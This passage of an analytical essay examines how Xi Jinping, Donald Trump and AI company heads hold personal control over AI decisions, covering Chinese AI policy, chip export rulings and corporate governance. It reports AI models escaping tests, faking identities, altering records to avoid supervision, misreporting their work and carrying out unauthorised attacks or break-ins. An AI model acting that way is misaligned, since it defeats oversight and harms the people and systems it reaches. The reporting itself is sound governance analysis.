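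Choices that Xi and his staff did not have to make are somewhat better evidence of his views. His staff added the word "unprecedented" in 2025, and in 2026 he travelled to Shanghai to speak about AI himself. In June 2024 he wrote a warm public letter to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University. A month earlier, Yao had co-written an article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that people might lose control of advanced AI. But the letter marked Yao's twenty years of teaching in China, and Xi may have written it only for that reason.

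Other choices suggest less interest in the newest systems. Helen Toner, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described the April 2025 lecturer, Zheng Nanning, as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. She also noted that Xinhua's report mentioned neither large language models nor AGI. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered the most extreme risks. Xi named no technology or scenario, so his words are consistent with either view.

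The word "controllable" is ambiguous too. In the phrase from 2018, it describes how AI should behave. In 2025, Xi called for "independent and controllable" chips and basic software, where DigiChina's editor explains that the word means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. A state security official might take it to mean control by the party. Counting every reference Xi makes to control as a sign that he fears runaway AI would therefore overstate how often he expresses that fear.

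### Three readings of Beijing's aims

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who wrote for the DigiChina forum, thinks China's leaders believe they can win the competition with the United States by using AI across the economy. On this reading, they would see AGI as a distraction, which would explain why the government worked on market reform and access to computing power and data after ChatGPT appeared instead of investing heavily in a few chosen AGI companies. Toner's observations about the 2025 session also support this reading.

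Other contributors disagreed. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership saw falling behind as an existential threat, and summed up the session as "game on for AI supremacy". Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought officials quietly support AGI, provided it is useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, goes much further and argues that AGI has become a central goal of state planning, alongside wide use of AI. Much of the evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures that included exploring new paths towards AGI. Anhui held a national competition for applications of general AI, with more than 300 teams and subsidies for winners who set up in the province. Shanghai listed its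 own branches of AGI research in April 2025.

Much of the evidence depends on translation, because officials use the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, for ordinary general-purpose models as well as for human-level machines. A contest for applications in Anhui was surely about the former. Johnson quotes the term from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, but then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. Where Xi did not use it in 2018, Johnson infers that he took it for granted. By that reasoning, almost any remark about advanced research would count as support for AGI. The Politburo's words are better evidence. In April 2023 it told officials to attach importance to developing general AI and to guard against the risks, though it may have meant systems like ChatGPT.

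The two sides also disagree about how to read the State Council's "AI+" plan, published in August 2025, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Johnson treats these dates as milestones for applied AGI. But the targets measure how many people use AI, and a country could meet them without building anything close to human-level AI.

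Spending might indicate Chinese ambition in AI better than vocabulary does. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud computing and AI over three years, while Amazon alone planned to invest around $100 billion in 2025. But export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, so their lower spending may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition.

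According to the third reading, the party puts its own control first. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI in September 2026 in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the six risks he listed. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use AI to make rumours and propaganda cheaply, followed by cyberattacks, espionage, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. He did not list AI escaping human control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the party worries most about its hold on the political process.

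Chen's article is good evidence of what the security ministry fears, but any security ministry would rank subversion first. Two weeks earlier the Cyberspace Administration had listed five risks, and Jiemian's report on them, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), includes "loss of control" in its keywords. The most detailed discussion in the official press came in October from Hu Naying, an official at a research institute under the industry ministry. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu described models that broke out of their tests into real systems, invented identities and altered records to avoid supervision. The institute had reproduced some of this behaviour. Hu added that the incidents did not show that AI was generally out of control. These examples show that officials can discuss the danger in public and that those closest to the technology do so.

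How Xi would react to bad news depends on which reading is right. If he mainly wants adoption, he would give up little by pausing the most advanced training runs. If AGI is a national goal, a pause would require him to reverse himself. If his first concern is the party's power, he would act quickly against a model that spread forbidden opinions but might be slower to notice one that deceived its testers without saying anything forbidden.

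### Who decides and who advises

Xi chairs the party's national security commission and its cyberspace commission, whose working office is the Cyberspace Administration. A separate Central Science and Technology Commission has directed research policy since 2023 under Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier whom some observers consider a possible successor to Xi. Below these bodies, the industry ministry promotes AI in factories, the state planning agency guides the building of data centres, and the science ministry funds research. Ministries can argue about a policy before Xi decides and stall it afterward, but they cannot refuse him.

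At least one member of the Standing Committee, Ding Xuexiang, has argued publicly for caution. At Davos in January 2025, he compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, which let the driver use the accelerator with confidence. Xi later used a similar image, describing AI as a horse that should gallop with both "speed and stability". Outsiders cannot tell whether Ding helped to form Xi's view or was repeating it.

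Scientists can reach the leadership through study sessions, advisory committees and personal standing. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chairs an expert committee on AI governance, have both signed international warnings about extreme risks. The national committee on AI strategy has a broader membership, including Zhao Chunjiang, who is best known for work on digital farming. He called for five layers of technical defence at a security conference in June 2026 (Zhu 2026, *赵春江：面对人工智能背景下安全新变化，应搭建五层技术防御体系*). A Politburo session normally hears a single outside specialist, so, as with Song Jian's population forecasts, members who can't check the specialist's reasoning have nobody else in the room to check it for them.

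The companies know most about the newest models. Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Company heads have obvious reasons to promise Xi a lot and avoid worrying him. Puel observes that Chinese technology bosses stayed quiet in September 2026, when several American ones called for slower development at the frontier. They may not share the worry, or they may think it unwise to voice it before Xi does.

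Xi's own statements also shape the advice he gets, and an adviser who starts by learning the leader's position is likely to repeat the leader's errors. Before Chen turned to the risks, he set out eight aspects of Xi's guidance on AI and told officials to study them "fully, accurately, and comprehensively" (translated by Cowhig, 2026).

### How far his word carries

Xi can stop an industry when he wants to. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was to begin. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had made the decision personally. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and within months the tutoring company New Oriental had dismissed 60,000 people.

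Xi has much more trouble getting local officials to do what he asks when they would rather not. Between 2014 and 2018 he gave six instructions about illegal villas in the Qinling Mountains, in Shaanxi province. Local officials first reported that they had found and dealt with 202. After Xi sent a central team in 2018, the total turned out to be nearly 1,200. The July 2025 question about provinces and AI reflects the same problem. For years he had called AI strategic, and officials had responded by building projects that would look strategic.

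In Johnson's chronology, Beijing, Anhui and Inner Mongolia all had programmes for general AI before the "AI+" plan of August 2025, so local governments often moved before the central government. They may have been following its hints, competing for investment, or both.

Closing tutoring companies or suspending a listing takes action by a few offices, and everyone can see whether it has happened. Finding illegal villas depended on honest reports from the people who had allowed them. An order to stop training large AI models would be more like closing the tutoring companies, while an order to train them carefully would be much more like finding the villas.

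### If Xi came to fear loss of control

Xi might be convinced by a serious incident, or by somebody he trusts taking him through a case like those Hu described. He could then order every company to stop training models above a certain size, forbid the publication of weights and put inspectors in data centres. The state owns the electricity grid, so he could also have the power cut. Xi's orders could take effect within days, and no American president could issue them on the same authority. Concentrated power could then prevent a disaster while a government with many veto players was still debating what to do.

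China has shut down computers on a large scale before. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, it accounted for about 44 percent of the world's bitcoin mining in May 2021. The government ordered the mines to close, and China's measured share fell to zero by July. It was back at 22 percent in September, as miners reopened in secret or stopped hiding. A data centre that trains advanced AI is larger and easier to find than a bitcoin mine. But some Chinese companies train models in South-East Asia, outside the Chinese grid, and model weights that companies have already published would remain in use everywhere.

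The industry ministry would object that the halt endangered growth, and companies would object that it was ruining them. The armed forces would have the strongest argument, that the Americans were continuing. None of them could outvote Xi, so they would have to persuade him, and his purges have left the army with fewer senior commanders. They would be more likely to ask for exceptions than to oppose the halt outright. The resulting order might halt everyone except a secret state laboratory, where the most dangerous work would continue without the scrutiny that companies get from customers and foreign researchers.

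An unnecessary halt would be hard to recognise as a mistake, because conditions in China would look the same whether or not it had prevented a disaster. The only test would be what happened in countries that carried on. Suppose Xi believes that unrestricted development has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster within five years, with the risk constant from year to year. The chance of getting through any one year is then about 87 percent, so each year without a disaster abroad should lower the odds he gives this belief, against there being no danger, by only about 13 percent. After five such years he should have halved those odds, but by then China would have lost its place in the industry.

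In practice Xi would probably change course earlier, under pressure from visible losses. The reversal could then be abrupt and unprepared, as it was with zero-COVID. If companies had spent the halt improving their safety tests, restarting would be safer than never having stopped. If the order had made it unwise even to discuss restarting, they would resume with the old tests and a strong urge to catch up.

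### If Xi came to think that speed decides the contest

Several things could persuade Xi that the first country to build much stronger AI will have a lasting advantage. Chen lists two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks have entered an industrial age. Xi could also read Trump's rejection of global rules in Shenzhen as a sign that the United States will not slow down. The "AI+" plan and the state's habit of mobilising resources would give him the means to act on that belief.

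Xi could gather the country's best chips in one or two laboratories, order banks to lend to them and give them priority for electricity. He could waive the security assessment for new public services and order the army to adopt new systems before it had finished testing them. The waivers would take effect at once, and the chips would move within months. No order would make Chinese chip factories match the best foreign ones, but officials might promise this anyway, as the steel ministry promised the impossible in 1958.

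The decision would rest on a comparison that Xi can't make with any confidence. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance that China leads by *a* percentage points and the chance of losing control of AI by *b* points. Hurrying is then worth it only if

(harm from losing control) / (gain from leading) < a / b

If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1, Xi should hurry unless losing control would do more than ten times as much harm as leading would do good. If *b* is really 3, that threshold falls to about 3.3. Nobody knows *b* to within a factor of three, and loss of control might cost China everything, so the ratio of harm to benefit could be enormous. In a government where several people shared the decision, those with different estimates of *b* would have to debate them, but Xi's own estimate could settle the matter without anyone asking him what it is.

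Fewer people would object to a race than to a halt. The industry ministry, the provinces and most companies would gain money or freedom from regulation, though companies that had to hand over their chips would resent it. Scientists such as Yao could warn Xi privately. The security services might slow the race somewhat, because they distrust systems whose answers they can't predict. But their rules on political content apply to products the public uses, and the dangerous stage of a race would happen inside laboratories, which the 2023 rules don't cover.

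An error of this kind would also stay hidden longer. Progress is easy to see because every new model comes with scores that officials can put in a report. Hu writes that an AI agent's abnormal actions can be hard to spot among many normal ones, and that a single evaluation misses what changes when developers update a model or give it new tools. The first sign would probably be a strange log in a laboratory. The engineer who found it would have to tell a manager with a deadline, who would have to tell an official with a target. Peng Dehuai was far more senior than any of these people, and Mao removed him as defense minister after he criticized the Great Leap Forward in a private letter at Lushan in 1959.

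### The existing checks, and whether he could set them aside

China does have safety rules for AI. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI safety governance framework, which lists loss of control as a danger and recommends that people make the final decisions. The framework is non-binding guidance. A third version apparently followed in September 2026, although the account of it that Cowhig posted came from ChatGPT. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. Hu calls for a regular cycle of testing and correction so that such requirements are put into practice.

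The emergency system is newer and less developed. The government revised its national emergency plan in February 2025, and Wagner and Zhou say the revision has mechanisms similar to those Xi asked for two months later. Since November 2025 companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, but a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory without damaging a network may not count as one. Xi repeated his request for monitoring and early warning almost word for word in July 2026, and three months later Hu was still asking the state to improve its reporting of AI incidents. Hu also noted that Chinese testing methods remain incomplete for models under development, dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring after release.

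Xi could suspend any of these rules. They come from ministries and committees beneath him, and the courts that might enforce them answer to the party. The rules still offer some protection against his errors, because they give nervous officials something to cite. An engineer can report that a model failed a required test without criticising Xi, whereas saying the race is going too fast would criticise him. If the standards named a specific result that always stopped a training run, Xi would have to overrule it openly and by name. That would not restrain him if he had made up his mind, but it would stop him from overriding the limit without noticing.

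The best-known international check is the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Xi and Joe Biden made in Lima in November 2024. It covers only the decision to use the weapons and doesn't mention software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. Neither country can inspect the other's systems. Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary said humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since it could describe a soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

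Xi could drop the commitment to human control of nuclear weapons without telling anyone, but he has a selfish reason to keep it. A machine able to launch missiles would take the country's most important decision away from him, and so would a general who controlled the machine. Personal rule and human control are more compatible here than anywhere else in AI policy. But if Xi feared that an American first strike might kill him before he could respond, he would have a reason to want an automatic system that could retaliate without him.

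Through the new safety channel with Washington, the Americans might tell Xi about a dangerous result while his own officials were still deciding whether to report it, because the Americans don't owe him their jobs. But they would have their own reasons to exaggerate or conceal, and Xi would know it. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the two countries share a risk from AI but that competition between them looms.

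## Presidents and company founders with personal control over AI decisions

An American president has less power over AI than Xi, but he decides almost alone which AI chips can be exported. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets him restrict exports of sensitive goods and exempts those decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies. The Commerce Department issues the licences, and the president can dismiss its secretary at any time. Unless Congress passes a new law, the president's beliefs therefore largely determine whether Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, may sell them to China.

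### Trump's decisions on selling chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump shortly before the reversal. In August Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chips if it paid the government 15 percent of the proceeds. He then considered allowing sales of a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio talked him out of it before he met Xi in October. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in exchange for a 25 percent share of the proceeds.

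Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Huang largely convinced Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, with a national security argument. Huang said that if China can buy weaker American chips, it will stay dependent on them and have less reason to develop its own. Opponents answer that the chips help Chinese companies, some with military ties, to catch up. It is too early to tell who is right. But Huang needed to persuade only Trump, and his company stood to earn billions if he succeeded.

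In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule that it would consider H200 licences case by case instead of refusing them by default. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 chips of this class to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon links both to the Chinese military. Nvidia says it shipped only limited numbers.

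American officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six high-level sources, write that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled it. On 5 November Lutnick met Rubio, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the defence secretary and the trade representative, all of whom wanted the restrictions. When Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, they all went to the Oval Office. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who sided with the majority, and told the group to go ahead. Lutnick warned that this would start a trade war, and outside the office he offered to come back with some options. Lutnick's department denies that Bessent confronted him.

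Lutnick's resistance depended on his access to Trump, because he had no right to refuse and Trump could have dismissed him. One official said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump in private to change the president's mind, a tactic that works only when a single person decides. Musk was hardly a neutral adviser, since his AI company competes with Chinese ones.

On 16 November the administration announced a new rule to close the loophole. Lutnick had delayed the restrictions, and the rule now gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes officials preparing for a Chinese response in the week of Trump's trip. Nvidia said that week it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and on 20 November Bessent said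 no further restrictions were needed.

In nineteen months the administration had stopped sales, loosened the limits twice and begun to tighten them again. Scott Gehlbach, one of Blattman's co-authors, told UChicago Harris (2025) that economic performance depends above all on whether a government can make credible commitments. Neither Nvidia nor its customers could have treated any of these decisions as a credible commitment.

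### What Congress and the courts can block

The courts have played little part in the chip decisions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a licence application, so the 15 percent arrangement looked open to challenge. But the obvious party to sue was Nvidia, which gained from it. The later 25 percent charge is a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which makes it harder to challenge. Courts are a stronger check when a decision costs someone money. In February 2026, after importers sued, the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the sweeping tariffs Trump had imposed under it.

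Congress can do more, but it is slow. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to strip a chip measure called the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to put three new measures into the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act would limit sales of chip-making equipment.

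Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If Trump vetoed this one, two-thirds of each house could override the veto, as they did with an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

The AI Overwatch Act would also give Congress thirty days to block licences for other advanced chips, but this power may be weak in practice. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to block an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. For decades Congress has had a similar period to object to large arms sales, and it has never stopped one this way.

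If the defence bill becomes law this winter, that will be about a year after Trump cleared the H200. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a year's delay does limited harm. The same delay would do far more harm if the president had allowed something irreversible, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

### Whether the United States is becoming more personalist

Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* argues that American government is losing its institutional character. Conservative lawyers have long promoted the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the president controls the whole executive branch, and Trump has used it to treat every official as an extension of himself. He also dominates the Republican Party in a way no earlier president did. The essay notes that neither the party's China hawks nor its free-marketeers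 denounced the 15 percent fee when he announced it. It likens his dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics to killing the messenger.

The essay relies on a growth penalty that Blattman and colleagues found by comparing autocracies, and that penalty may not apply to a democracy. It also acknowledges that the United States remains more democratic than Mexico was under its ruling party, and that China has held up better under Xi than the essay's author expected.

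American elections still remove leaders. Voters removed Trump in 2020, and his attempt to overturn the result failed, partly because Republican state officials and judges he had appointed refused to help. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and removing him sooner would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The new majority will not be able to override his vetoes without Republican votes.

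The midterms show that a president's party can still lose, which most personalist systems don't allow, but they don't test whether Republican politicians will refuse Trump. The chip measures are better evidence of that, because Republicans such as Senator Jim Banks were pushing them months before the election. But Trump had approved tougher action himself by the time Scott signed off, so supporting the measures took less courage than it would have in 2025. Trump has had something close to personal rule over chip policy for nearly two years, though the political system can still take that power away from him.

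A president can also influence AI companies without formal power over them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer. A company that needs export licences, government contracts and goodwill has reason to agree to such a request, and courts have no order to review.

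### Who can overrule the heads of AI companies

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while other investors' shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, his share of the votes is

10s / (1 + 9s)

Zuckerberg owns about 13.6 percent of Meta. That stake gives him 61 percent of the votes, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, and he would keep a majority of the votes until it fell below one-eleventh. The board can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace the board. Proposals to end this unequal voting power fail every time because he votes against them.

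Investors who disagree with Zuckerberg can only sell their shares. Between September 2021 and November 2022 Meta's share price fell by about three-quarters, partly because of his spending on virtual reality. He responded by dismissing 11,000 people, but he economised mostly outside virtual reality, and that division's annual loss grew from about $14 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2024. His changes of mind also set the direction of Meta's AI work. In 2024 he published an essay in favour of releasing model weights, and a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which weights it released.

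Musk probably has even firmer control of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. According to Federal Communications Commission filings from before the merger, he held about 42 percent of the shares and 79 percent of the votes, though both figures have presumably changed since. He moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package. A higher court later reversed that ruling. The pressure that has changed xAI's behaviour came from outside the company. In January 2026, after people used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real women and children, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. xAI then restricted the feature.

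Sam Altman has no controlling stake in OpenAI, and its board has used its power to remove him. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. The dismissal also put at risk a planned share sale that was worth a great deal to many employees. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Like Khrushchev's opponents in 1957, the directors had a formal majority but lacked the support of the people whose cooperation they needed.

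OpenAI has since rebuilt its formal checks. In 2024 it announced that a safety committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would be briefed on major releases and could delay them. When the company changed its legal form in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. The board could therefore dismiss Altman again, but directors may hesitate because his 2023 dismissal was reversed within days.

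Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders, according to an October 2026 *Fortune* article on the company's filing to go public. The trust, whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders. They lose this special vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

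Amodei has less personal power than Zuckerberg on paper, because he shares the vote with six colleagues. But the cofounders probably share many beliefs about AI, and the trustees are more likely to judge independently. There is no public record of the trustees opposing the founders on a major decision, so it is hard to know whether they would prevail. If most of the staff sided with Amodei, the trust could face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023.

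### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* had already broken the story, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests it was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

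Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. An earlier version let the chief executive appoint the advisory group and overrule it, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The published thresholds mainly concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and obedience, for which the 2025 version sets no fixed pass mark.

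No published rule appears to have required OpenAI to hold the model back. Its staff tested the model against the company's own standard, and somebody with authority decided to hold it back. Stanciuc quotes Jain explaining the decision but doesn't say who made it. The procedure still mattered, because without the tests no one would have had the evidence. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says that the company's researchers had raised the concerns.

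Circumstances made caution easier that month. OpenAI's test agents had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. But OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference, and cancelling a flagship product just before it was presumably embarrassing. The same leaders might have decided differently in a quieter month or if a rival had been further ahead.

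OpenAI can also rewrite its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it might release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, and that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. The law now limits this freedom slightly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European requirements, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the law does not let the state block a release.

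Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic, and trailing companies have strong reasons to release whatever they have. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the industry is a polyarchy, so one careless company can release a dangerous model even if the others hold back. Jackson would have governments assess models before release. This would add a second check, though if the president personally controlled the agency doing the assessments, a company's fate might depend on its access to him, as Nvidia's has.

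Jackson also notes that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI left it on the market. The company said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, which it had shelved, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November. Holding back GPT-6.1 gave OpenAI about seven weeks for further work.

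The table lists who can formally stop or remove each of these leaders, and whether anyone has done so.

| Leader | Formal check | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, on chip exports | Congress can change the law, over his veto if two-thirds of each house agree, or impeach and remove him | Not on chips, as of 4 December 2026. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in 2021, and the Senate acquitted him after both impeachments |
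| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | The board can dismiss him, but he can replace the board | No |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | The board can dismiss him, but he can probably replace the board | No |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The board can dismiss him, and its safety committee can delay a release | The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days. The committee has not publicly overruled him |
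| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The board can dismiss him, and a trust elects most of its members | The trust has elected directors, but the board has never dismissed him |
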